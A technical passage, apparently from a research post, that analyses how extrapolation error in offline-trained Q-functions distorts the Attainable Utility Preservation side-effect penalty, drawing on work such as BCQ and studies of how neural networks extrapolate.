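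*SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving agents from offline to online training, describes how extrapolation error compounds. Overestimating an unseen action makes the target too high, and the inflated Q-values then lead the policy to choose bad unseen actions more often.

### When the error is exactly zero

Extrapolation error has an exact form when the Q-values are stored in a finite table. Fujimoto and colleagues build a second decision process from the batch, with the same states and actions as the real one but with transition probabilities equal to the frequencies in the data. If two of the three recorded kicks sent the card under the fridge, a kick in this process sends it there with probability 2/3. A state-action pair with no records leads to an extra terminal state, and the reward for that step is the pair's initial Q-value. By their Theorem 1, Q-learning on the batch converges to the optimal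 values of this empirical process, not those of the real one.

For a policy π, let $Q^\pi$ be its true value, $Q_B^\pi$ its value in the empirical process, and $\epsilon = Q^\pi - Q_B^\pi$ the extrapolation error. Writing *p* for the real transition probabilities and $p_B$ for the empirical ones, the error satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon(s,a) ={}& \sum_{s'}\big(p(s'|s,a)-p_B(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_B^\pi(s',a')\Big)\\
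&+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the error introduced at this step, which is the gap between real and empirical probabilities weighted by how much each outcome is worth. For the three lucky kicks it is (0.5 − 1) × 10 + (0.5 − 0) × 4 = −3, the true value of 7 minus the estimate of 10. The second line adds the errors of later steps, discounted by γ. A pair with perfect data can therefore still have a wrong value because of errors at pairs the policy visits afterward.

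Lemma 1 follows from this formula. A policy's values are free of extrapolation error for every possible reward function if and only if the empirical transition probabilities match the real ones at every pair the policy visits. In a random environment, a perfect match may take infinitely many samples. In a deterministic environment, one record of each pair is enough, so the error is zero for every reward function exactly when every pair the policy visits is in the batch (Theorem 2). Fujimoto and colleagues call such a policy batch-constrained. At least one exists if the batch contains the starting state and every state that a recorded step leads to is either terminal or also in the batch. Data collected as whole episodes satisfy the second condition.

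AUP needs a guarantee that covers every reward function, because its auxiliary rewards are often random. Theorem 2 also shows that an exact penalty requires more data than records of the chosen action and the no-op in the current state. The batch must also cover the best way to pursue the auxiliary reward after each of those two actions.

### Two agents, identical data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested neural networks in Hopper, a simulation in which a one-legged robot learns to hop. They used DDPG, an algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as the force applied at a joint. DDPG trains a Q-network alongside a policy network and adjusts the policy toward the actions to which the Q-network assigns the highest values. In each of three experiments, one agent supplied the data, and a second agent with its own random starting weights learned from that data without acting.

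| Experiment | Data | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything the first agent did in 1 million training steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety | Performed worse than the first agent, with highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The first agent's growing record of experience, from which both agents trained at the same time | Performed much worse in every trial, with diverging values |
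| Imitation | 1 million steps by an expert, a fully trained agent | Soon took actions the expert wouldn't take, and failed to learn |

The concurrent experiment is the most surprising because both agents used the same algorithm and learned at the same time from the same incoming data. The first agent learned to hop and its values stayed stable, so the data were good enough for DDPG to learn from. The second agent differed only in its random starting weights and in never acting. Because its weights were different, it favored different actions, and the data contained few examples of their results.

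The imitation result shows that better behavior in the data doesn't solve the problem. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its data contain little evidence that other actions are bad. The second agent's Q-network overestimated the value of some of these actions, and the policy network became more likely to choose them.

The researchers measured the error in the Q-network's predictions by taking 100 state-action pairs from the data, running the current policy from each to the end of the episode, and comparing the returns with the predictions. The AUP experiments lack a check like this.

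Random data can be enough when the environment is small. In two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 random steps. This is consistent with the AUP gridworlds, where random exploration could visit nearly everything. Fujimoto and colleagues note that in larger environments, a random policy generally fails to cover enough of the states.

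The problem also occurs with discrete actions. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) collected 10 million steps of Atari play from a single partly trained agent, and standard algorithms trained on those data performed poorly. Earlier work had found that standard algorithms do well on Atari when the batch is an agent's entire training history of 50 million steps. That batch was larger and came from many successive policies, so it probably contained more of the actions that the new agent had to evaluate.

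### Why acting corrects the error

An online agent also makes this kind of mistake, but usually corrects it. If it overestimates an action, it tries the action, gets less than expected, and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error may even be useful online, because it leads the agent to explore what it knows least about. An offline agent can't try the action, so its overestimate stays. Correcting an underestimate requires exploration even online, such as sometimes acting at random, because an agent otherwise avoids actions that look bad.

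In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. An active agent learned by playing, and a passive agent trained on the same data in the same order. The passive agent generally did much worse, a result they call the tandem effect. On average, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

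To find the cause, they gave the passive agent the active agent's bootstrapped targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in performance closed only slightly. In another test, they copied a trained agent, froze one copy so that it only supplied data, and trained the other copy on those data. The second copy played well at first, and its data came from a policy identical to the one it started with, but its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

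The collapse happened even when the copy learned to predict the returns in the data, without bootstrapping or taking a maximum during training. Its predictions were accurate for common actions but often badly wrong for rare ones, so it chose poor actions when it relied on them. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. They attribute it to the combination of narrow data and a network that generalizes wrongly from that data. PPO may have fitted the SafeLife auxiliary network mostly to returns, with little bootstrapping, but this result suggests that would not have made its values reliable for rare actions.

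More training on the same data made passive agents worse. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

This is encouraging for Turner and colleagues' proposal to train the auxiliary Q-functions and the penalized policy together, but the two cases differ. The passive Atari agent chose actions using the same Q-values that needed correcting, so it tended to try the actions it overestimated. A penalized agent chooses actions to do its task and avoid the penalty. If an auxiliary Q-function overestimates the value of a strategy for earning auxiliary reward, the penalized agent has no particular reason to try that strategy. Joint training would add the states the agent visits to the auxiliary data, but not necessarily the actions that would expose the error. In the gridworlds, random exploration supplied those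 actions.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues propose keeping the policy close to the batch. When Q-values are stored in a table, their only change to Q-learning is to take the maximum in the target over just the actions that the batch contains for the next state. They prove that this converges to the best policy available within the batch if the environment is deterministic and the data was collected as whole episodes. From any state in the batch, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

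In continuous control, an agent almost never sees exactly the same state and action twice, so their deep version, BCQ, relies on similarity. It has four steps:

1. A generative network learns which actions are typical in each state, and proposes ten of them.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, within a fixed limit.
3. Two Q-networks estimate the value of each adjusted action. The training target gives a weight of 0.75 to the lower estimate and 0.25 to the higher one, which penalizes actions on which the networks disagree.
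4. When the agent acts, it picks the adjusted action that one of the Q-networks values most.

BCQ imitates the data when it uses one proposed action and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its extrapolation error, as the number of proposed actions and the size of the allowed adjustment grow without limit.

In the three Hopper experiments and a fourth with noisy demonstrations, BCQ was the only algorithm that always matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data. Only plain imitation of the expert beat BCQ, and only on the expert data. BCQ's value estimates also stayed stable. In the noisy task, BCQ clearly outperformed the expert, which acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions.

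On expert data, loosening BCQ's adjustment limit lowered its performance and made its values less stable, as one would expect if the constraint prevents the error. The researchers also tried having a policy choose the actions on which 4 or 10 separately trained Q-networks agreed most. This stabilized the values but didn't keep the policy close to the expert's actions.

A batch constraint can also be too strict. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020) note in *Offline Learning for Planning* that BCQ can do worse than ordinary deep Q-learning on data from a random policy. A large random dataset contains most actions, so there is little extrapolation to prevent, and the constraint only limits improvement.

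A further problem for AUP is that the penalty is supposed to measure what the agent could achieve with any action, but a batch-constrained auxiliary Q-function would measure only what it could achieve with actions like those in the data. If the data lack the best way to pursue an auxiliary reward, the constrained value will be too low, even though it is correct for the best policy within the batch. An offline agent can tolerate this underestimate because it only needs a policy that works.

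### What still causes the error

Later methods have made offline learning much more dependable, but extrapolation error remains a problem. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes how extrapolated values enter the targets and spread through learning. It divides the usual remedies into methods that keep the policy near the data and methods, such as conservative Q-learning, that change the value estimates to discourage actions the data doesn't support.

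A search for high-valued actions can readily leave the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained Q-networks using only recorded actions, even in the targets, and then searched for each network's highest-valued action. In one Hopper dataset, the average recorded action had 62% of the maximum possible size, while the average highest-valued action had 95%. In three other datasets, the recorded actions averaged 81% to 84% and the highest-valued ones 98% or 99%. Outside the data, the networks tended to continue the trend they had learned at its edge, so where values were rising, the search went to the limit of the robot's action range. Layer normalization, a common way to limit network outputs, changed these figures by at most one percentage point.

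More sophisticated policies have the same weakness. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that turn random noise into an action in several small steps, and tests ways to steer those steps toward higher Q-values. The method that used the Q-function's slope at actions outside the data reached the highest Q-values, but its actions were the least like those in the data and performed poorly.

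Q-values can be badly wrong even when the data cover every state and action evenly. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated combination lock, a chain of up to 4,096 states with one correct action in each, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The even coverage ruled out extrapolation error in the original sense, but ordinary deep Q-learning still made large errors, which grew with distance from the end of the chain. A version that bootstraps only once every 64 steps was far more accurate, although both fitted their own training targets about equally well.

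They found signs of the same problem in simulated robotics with up to a billion recorded steps. None of the four standard offline methods they tested solved all four tasks, and making the networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix this. *Transitive RL* (2025) gives the same explanation, that each update aims at a biased target and the biases accumulate. It adds that bootstrapping every *n* steps shortens the chain of updates only by a constant factor.

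Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, put this in exact form. Call the difference between an estimate and its one-step target a residual. Without discounting, and with a fixed policy in a deterministic chain, the error in a state's value equals the sum of all the residuals from there to the end:

$$Q_t - Q_t^\pi = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} e_\tau$$

Here *H* is the length of the chain and $e_\tau$ is the residual at step τ. The training loss measures the typical size of one residual, not the sum of the residuals. If each residual is about 0.1 and their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the error after 400 steps is about 0.1 × √400 = 2. If they all have the same sign, the error is about 0.1 × 400 = 40.

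In practice, the error can grow much faster than it would if the residuals had random signs. On their own version of the combination lock, the error of ordinary one-step learning rose about a thousandfold when the chain became eight times longer. Residuals of constant size and random sign would have less than tripled it. So on longer chains, the residuals must have been larger, or more of them must have shared a sign.

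Xu and colleagues reduce the accumulation of error by using targets that span several recorded steps before bootstrapping. A target continues through a recorded action only if the Q-network's estimate for that action is at least as high as its estimate for the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the data. On six sets of simulated robot tasks, the method's average success rate was 74%, compared with 49% for the best fixed-length method. They acknowledge that the method relies on the Q-network's ranking of actions, which can be wrong.

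Discounting limits the accumulation to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 33 at SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and 250 at the 0.996 that worked best in the gridworld with the crate. Kim and Lee note that the theoretical worst-case bound on extrapolation error grows faster, with 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 1,100 at 0.97 and 62,500 at 0.996. Actual errors may be far below this bound, but a low training loss still would not show that an auxiliary Q-network is accurate, even in the states it was trained on.

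### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Most of this research concerns unfamiliar actions in familiar states. As Angelotti and colleagues observe, offline Q-learning computes values only at states in the batch, so only the action can be new during training. An offline agent may reach new states once it starts acting, and its policy may fail there, but its values in those states can't affect the training targets because training has already finished.

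A frozen auxiliary Q-network, by contrast, is used mainly after its training ends, in states that may not appear in its training data. BCQ's main safeguard, preferring actions that resemble the recorded ones, gives little protection in a new state because no actions were recorded there. Even the no-op's value in such a state is an extrapolation.

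## What does a Q-function return in a state it has never seen?

The AUP penalty depends only on the difference between the Q-values of the chosen action and the no-op, so an error that both values share does not change the penalty. Suppose the household robot enters a room unlike any in its data, where waiting and stepping forward are each worth 10 in auxiliary reward. If the Q-function returns 50 for both, each value is off by 40, but the difference is correctly zero. If it returns 12 for stepping forward and 8 for waiting, each value is off by only 2, but the robot is penalized for a difference of 4.

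### Tables

In Turner and colleagues' gridworld Q-tables, a state the agent never enters keeps its initial values. If those values are all equal, the differences between them are zero and so is the penalty, even for an action that would destroy everything the agent could use.

If the table starts at zero, dividing by SCALE, the sum of the no-op values, gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the table starts at 1 everywhere, SCALE is positive, but the penalty is still zero.

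If each Q-table entry instead starts at a random number between 0 and 1, the absolute gap between two entries averages 1/3 and the no-op entry averages 1/2. With many auxiliary rewards, the ratio of the average gap to the average no-op entry is near 2/3, so every action other than the no-op appears to change the agent's auxiliary ability by two thirds. At the gridworlds' λ of 0.67, each of these actions would incur a penalty of about 0.45, nearly half the reward for reaching the goal.

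The gap can be much larger in a state that the data cover only partly. For example, a table might start at zero, with γ = 0.996 and a learning rate of 1. The agent enters a new cell and then moves right, into a familiar cell whose auxiliary value is 200. The entry for moving right jumps to about 200 while the no-op's entry is still zero, so the gap is about 200. If the agent later tries the no-op in the new cell, that entry also rises to about 200 and the gap falls below 1, but this can't happen once the table is frozen.

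Q-values that training never updated can also distort the gaps between action values in familiar states. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, illustrate this with a state that is missing from an offline dataset and happens to start with a high value. Offline training never changes that value. When the agent later reaches the state, Q-learning copies the high value back to the action that led there, and the agent starts to prefer a bad route.

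In an auxiliary table that starts at zero, the same mechanism makes the step into an unexplored state look destructive. If the data include that step but nothing the agent did afterward, the step's value is just its immediate reward, perhaps 0.5, while the no-op's value is 200. After division by SCALE, the penalty for entering the state is close to λ, which is almost the maximum and the same as for ending the episode. The agent then receives no penalty for whatever it does inside the state.

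### What the actions share in a neural network

A standard Q-network returns one value per action, as *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) describes, and the actions typically share every layer but the last. If *h(s)* is the list of numbers that the last shared layer computes from the state, each action's value is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, $Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$. The gap is then

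$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing) = (w_a - w_\varnothing)\cdot h(s) + (b_a - b_\varnothing)$$

The state affects the gap only through *h(s)*. If *h(s)* keeps growing as states get further from the data, the gap generally grows too. If *h(s)* is bounded, so is the gap. If *h(s)* settles at a fixed value far from the data, each action's gap is the same across all the states where it has settled.

Like a table, a network can also keep starting values that training never changes. Suppose one input is 1 when the board is clear of red cells and 0 otherwise, and no board in the data is clear. Gradient descent changes an input's weights in proportion to that input, so these weights keep their random starting values unless training also shrinks all weights, as some methods do. When the agent first clears a board, the input becomes 1 and shifts the two action values by amounts that training has not corrected.

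Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use a formula that expresses this more generally. For an extremely wide network trained to convergence on inputs *X* with targets *Y*, the output at a new input *x* is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the untrained network, and Θ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. If training on the recorded states has no effect at *x*, the second term is zero and the trained network returns the same value as the untrained one. Training usually has some effect, so the output combines the untrained network's random value with what carries over from the recorded states.

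### Growth in a straight line

Most research on how networks extrapolate concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper. Between data points, these pieces can follow a curve fairly closely. Beyond the last data point, no data constrain the function, and the outermost piece continues forever.

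Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. They also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they sampled the output along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the data to about ten times its range. A straight line fitted the outputs with R² above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, so the outputs usually became nearly linear right at the edge of the data.

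Straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true function is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that these networks learn a linear function everywhere, given enough training data extending in every direction. When they held one input constant during training, the error outside the training data was much larger, even though the function was still linear. The input for cleared boards is also constant during training, which suggests that an auxiliary network could fail when that input changes, even if the true values were simple.

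The penalty depends on whether the two lines have the same slope. Suppose both actions are worth 10 at the edge of the data, and the value rises by 0.5 per unit of distance for the chosen action and by 0.2 for the no-op. At a distance of 20, the values are 20 and 14, and the gap of 6 is as large as the gap for kicking the credit card under the fridge. If both values rose by 0.5 per unit, the gap would stay at zero, however wrong the values became.

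Dividing by SCALE can make this worse. If the no-op's value falls by 0.2 per unit instead, it reaches zero at a distance of 50. Near that point the ratio becomes very large, and beyond it SCALE is negative, which turns the penalty into a reward. Extrapolated values can be negative even when every auxiliary reward is positive. The SafeLife experiments avoided this problem because they didn't divide by SCALE.

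Other activation functions behave differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a network of GELU units and found that it diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows on one side and flattens toward zero on the other. Tanh-based units stay between −1 and 1, so using them in the last shared layer limits the gap.

Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size, also limits the network's output. Ziomek and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, one such layer anywhere keeps the output bounded at any distance from the data, on average over random starting weights. Without it, some datasets lead to unbounded outputs. They also fitted small networks to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the data, the networks without layer normalization continued the trend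 at the edge, while those with it soon leveled off. But the guaranteed limit grows with the size of the dataset and can be far above any realistic value, so a bounded output can still be wrong.

In a toy regression, *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* fitted networks to a cone-shaped function using only data from a disc around its tip. Without layer normalization, the outputs outside the disc rose far above those inside. Normalization reduced them, but they stayed higher than the values in the data. When the researchers also multiplied the targets by up to 100, the outputs further out were closer to zero, relative to the values in the data. If an auxiliary network behaved this way for both the chosen action and the no-op, the gap between their Q-values would shrink too.

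### Drift toward a constant

Networks that take images or text show a different pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and product reviews by new users. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training data. The more unfamiliar the inputs were, the closer the outputs came to a constant, which was roughly the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a network trained on squared error, that constant is the average of its training targets.

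The researchers traced the drift to a poor match between unfamiliar inputs and the learned weights. This mismatch shrinks the signal from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. Networks with and without layer normalization showed similar trends.

One experiment by Kang and colleagues resembles a comparison with the no-op. A network predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes or for abstaining. A correct class earned 1, a wrong class earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. The average reward for naming a given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. On clear images, the gap between naming a class and abstaining should be 1 if the class is correct and −4 if it is wrong. As Kang and colleagues added noise, the predictions moved toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the gap approached −3.5 regardless of the image. The agent abstained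 more often, which was sensible in that task.

If an auxiliary network drifted this way, each action would have a fixed penalty in all sufficiently unfamiliar states, and the size of that penalty would depend on how the data were collected. Suppose first that the auxiliary policy tried every action equally often in the same states. The fixed penalty would then be the absolute value of the action's average signed gap. If an action raised the auxiliary value by 6 in half the states and lowered it by 6 in the rest, its fixed penalty would be zero, although its penalty in the data was always 6. In this case the drift can't raise an action's penalty above its training average, because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values.

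That limit no longer holds if the policy used different actions in different states. An auxiliary policy might mostly move when its reward is low and take the no-op once the reward is high. If returns averaged 14 after moving and 20 after the no-op, the constant gap for moving would be −6, even if the returns of the two actions never differed by more than 1 in any single state. A penalty based on that gap would reflect where the policy tended to take the no-op rather than the effect of moving.

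Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs away from the constant. Adding random bright and dark pixels to photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimates age, but blurring the photographs did not. The researchers suspect that the network responded to the speckled texture as it would to wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong signal if it contains a lot of something the network has learned to detect.

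### Which pattern would SafeLife follow?

The auxiliary network in SafeLife had three hidden ReLU layers. Its inputs, whether game screens or grids of cells, have many dimensions but a limited range, because a cell can't be more than fully present. The network's output therefore can't grow linearly without limit, and the setting is closer to Kang and colleagues' images. But a finished SafeLife board has ordinary cells in unusual numbers and arrangements, such as long rows of gray cells, and is not a blurred version of a familiar board. These arrangements could produce strong signals, as the speckled faces did. I would guess that some boards give nearly constant gaps and others give large ones.

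The experiments on value networks don't answer this question. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* examined new actions in recorded states, Ziomek and colleagues didn't test value networks, and Kang and colleagues left Q-learning to future work. A direct test would compare the learned gap with the true one in states increasingly unlike the data.

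### When a new state looks like an old one

So far the network's input has differed from everything in the data, but a new state can also produce a familiar input. Suppose the robot's camera is too coarse to show a credit card on the floor, and the floor was empty in every recorded room with this view. If there is now a card at the robot's feet, the network still returns the values for an empty floor, so the gap for stepping forward is about zero instead of 6. The error can also go the other way. If a card-shaped sticker looks exactly like a real card, the robot receives a penalty for a gap of 6 although stepping on the sticker does no harm.

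If a compressed description φ is the same for a new state and a recorded one, the network must return the same values for both. The gap may be ordinary in size and accurate for the recorded state but wrong for the new one. The network's input and output can't reveal this error, because φ omits the information that distinguishes the two states.

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues shrank the game screens by averaging blocks of pixels and converted colors to brightness. If a block covered four cells, two living cells of the same kind would give the same average wherever they were in the block, though in the Game of Life their arrangement can decide what survives. A red cell and a green cell of equal brightness would also look the same, although in one task the agent should remove red cells and leave green ones alone.

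It isn't clear whether the Q-network had this problem. Turner and colleagues write that they trained the auxiliary reward functions on the shrunken screens and used the game's internal representation for all other learning. But they also describe fitting a Q-network as training its auxiliary reward function, so the Q-network may have received either input. If it received the internal representation, it could have distinguished states that the encoder could not.

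In an Alignment Forum discussion of the experiments, a commenter named adamShimi raised a related concern. The encoder would probably miss a small but important change, such as the death of one person among many, so the Q-values would hardly differ. Turner replied that he didn't understand the encoder well enough to predict this. He thought distance was a bigger problem, because an agent's effect on something a mile away might not show up in any auxiliary value.

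### An uninformative reward and a false value

The commenter's concern is mainly about the auxiliary reward, which can fail even when the Q-values are accurate. On an unfamiliar screen, the reward can be uninformative, but only the Q-value can be false, because it is a prediction.

Suppose the encoder returns 0.4 for every screen the agent could still reach from a finished board, and the episode never ends. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, every action is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.97), or about 13.3. The true gap between any action and the no-op is therefore zero, even if the action destroys every green pattern, so a correctly computed penalty does nothing to prevent damage. If the Q-network returns 15 for destroying a green cell and 13.3 for the no-op, the gap of 1.7 is an error, even though it happens to discourage the damage.

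More data can correct the false value, but only a different auxiliary reward can make the true gap informative. An odd encoder output on the current screen has no direct effect on the gap, because the agent receives that reward whichever action it takes. For an auxiliary reward that depends only on the state,

$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s'_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s'_\varnothing)]\big)$$

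where $V^*$ is the value of the best action in a state, and $s'_a$ and $s'_\varnothing$ are the states that follow the action and the no-op. Turner made the same point when another commenter asked about setting γ to zero: the penalty would vanish. The gap consists entirely of predictions about the future, which are the part that needs data.

### Too small or too large

A frozen Q-function's value in a novel state is arbitrary because no data from that state constrain it. The starting weights, the network's design and the data from other states determine the value completely, so the agent gets the same wrong penalty on every visit. Training again from different starting weights might give a different penalty, which would also be the same on every visit.

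Errors that differ between the two actions tend to make the penalty too large for harmless actions, because the penalty uses the absolute value of the gap. Suppose the true gap is zero and each value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. If the two errors are independent, the absolute gap averages about 5.6. If they have a correlation of 0.99, as shared layers might produce, it averages about 0.6. Averaging over more auxiliary rewards doesn't remove this excess, because the absolute gaps are never negative and so can't cancel out.

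The direction of the error therefore depends on both the estimator and the action:

| Estimator | Gap in a novel state | Likely error in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Table with equal starting values | Zero | Too small for any action with a real effect |
| Table with random starting values | Fixed at random | Too large for harmless actions |
| Table starting at zero, with data for the action but not the no-op | Nearly the action's whole value | Too large |
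| ReLU network far from the data | Grows with distance unless the slopes match | Eventually too large |
| Network with layer normalization | Levels off | Either, within a limit |
| Network drifting toward a constant | The same for each action everywhere | Too small for unusually destructive actions, often too large for harmless ones |
| Any estimator that confuses the state with a recorded one | The recorded state's gap | Too small if the input omits the thing at risk |

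## How does a wrong auxiliary value change what the penalized policy does?

A wrong auxiliary value affects the penalized policy only through the penalty, which changes only if the errors for the chosen action and the no-op differ. Unless a source is cited, the reasoning below is an inference from the AUP formula, not a published result.

### From value error to penalty error

For one auxiliary reward, let e(a) be the learned value of the chosen action minus its exact value, and let e(∅) be the same difference for the no-op. The learned gap between the two actions equals the exact gap plus e(a) − e(∅). Adding *y* to a number changes its absolute value by at most |*y*|, so

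$$\Big|\;|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)|-|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\varnothing)|\;\Big|\;\le\;|e(a)-e(\varnothing)|$$

With several auxiliary rewards, the AUP penalty is off by at most the average of these differences. This bound is tighter than the sum of the two errors' sizes, which Turner and colleagues use in their convergence proof, because any error the two Q-values share cancels. This supports their suggestion to learn an action's advantage over inaction directly, since the penalty depends only on that advantage.

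The penalty can't fall below zero, so errors can make it too small by at most its exact value, but too large by any amount. When the robot kicks the credit card, the exact gap is 4 − 10 = −6, so the exact penalty is 6. An error difference of 6 reduces the penalty to zero. A difference of 12 makes the gap +6, so the penalty happens to be correct. A difference of 20 makes the penalty 14.

The no-op's penalty is always zero, because the formula subtracts its value from itself. But an error in that value affects the penalty of every other action in the state. If the no-op's value is 5 too high and nothing the robot can do has any real effect, every action except the no-op has a penalty of 5. An error in the value of any other action, such as kicking, affects only that action's penalty.

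Dividing by SCALE changes which errors cancel. With one auxiliary reward, SCALE is the no-op's value, so the exact ratio for the kick is 6/10. If the network adds 10 to the values of both the kick and the no-op, the gap between them is still 6 but SCALE is 20, and the ratio drops to 0.3. An overestimated SCALE shrinks the penalty even when the gap is right. If the network doubles both values, the ratio stays at 0.6, whereas without SCALE the penalty would double.

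### When the choice changes

The household robot carries its cup into a hallway unlike any in its data, where another credit card lies in the way. It can wait, kick the card out of reach or step carefully over it. Kicking the card or stepping over it earns 0.5 more task reward than waiting. The penalty weight λ is 0.1, there is no SCALE, and only this one step counts.

| Action | Exact auxiliary value | Learned auxiliary value | Reward with exact penalty | Reward with learned penalty |
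|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (no-op) | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Kick the card | 4 | 8 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Step over the card | 10 | 14 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |

With exact values, the robot steps over the card but won't kick it. The learned values reverse this, so it kicks the card but won't step over it. In both cases, the network overestimates the value of the moving action by 4 and underestimates the value of the no-op by 2. Together, these errors add 6 to the difference between the two values, which cancels the real gap for the kick and creates a false one for the harmless step.

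No value of λ fixes this. Raising it increases the penalty on the harmless step and leaves the kick unpenalized. Lowering it to 0.05 makes the step acceptable again, with a reward of 0.2, but the kick still scores higher.

Many errors don't change which action the policy chooses, because the weighted penalty for an action stays above or stays below what the action is worth. With exact auxiliary values, the weighted penalty for the kick exceeds what the kick is worth by 0.1, so an error must lower the unweighted penalty by more than 1 before the robot prefers kicking to waiting. If the kick were worth only 0.1, the error would have to lower the unweighted penalty by more than 5.

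### How errors add up over an episode

A simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value changes when the reward or the behavior of the environment is slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the tightest possible version. If the environment's behavior is exact and the reward is off by at most *d* at every step, any policy's value is off by at most

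$$d+\gamma d+\gamma^2 d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

The policy visits the same states with the same probabilities under either reward, so only the rewards it receives differ. This form of the lemma applies to SafeLife, where the penalized policy trained in the actual game and only its reward could be wrong. The limit is about 33*d* at SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and 250*d* at the gridworlds' γ of 0.996.

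Lobel and Parr also show that a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward can fall short of the best policy by up to twice that limit, or about 67*d* in SafeLife. The limit doubles because the wrong reward can undervalue the best policy by 33*d* and overvalue a worse one by the same amount.

An error comes close to the limit only if it recurs at nearly every step in the same direction. The robot's mistake about the kick happens once, so it shifts the value by at most 0.6. But a false penalty of 0.05 at every step the robot takes through an unfamiliar building can add up to about 1.7, which is more than the reward of 1 for delivering the cup. Underestimates of the penalty usually add up to less, because none can exceed the exact penalty, which is large mainly at the few steps that do damage. A policy of permanent inaction has no penalty error.

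The per-step error *d* can be large because the penalty compares long-run values. With an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.97, exact values range up to 33. Even if the network's outputs stay in that range, the gap can be wrong by up to 33, or 3.3 after multiplying by a λ of 0.1. Over an episode, the error can then add up to at most about 110.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes reward errors as mild compared with errors in a model of the environment, because the bound for a reward error contains 1/(1 − γ) and the bound for a model error contains 1/(1 − γ)². That comparison treats the size of the reward error as fixed. In AUP, the reward includes predicted values that already grow with 1/(1 − γ), so the worst-case effect of a reward error also grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

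### Why accuracy on the training data is not enough

The bound holds only if *d* limits the error in every state the policy may reach. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for example, states the lemma with the largest reward error over all states and actions. For a single policy, only the errors it encounters matter. But a learning algorithm compares many policies and keeps the one that scores best, so an error matters in any state those policies might reach.

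A reward that is perfect on the auxiliary data can still be badly wrong for the penalized policy. If the reward is off by 0.6 at every step in a region missing from the training data, its average error on that data is still zero. But the value of a policy that enters the region after 50 steps and stays there is wrong by up to 4.4.

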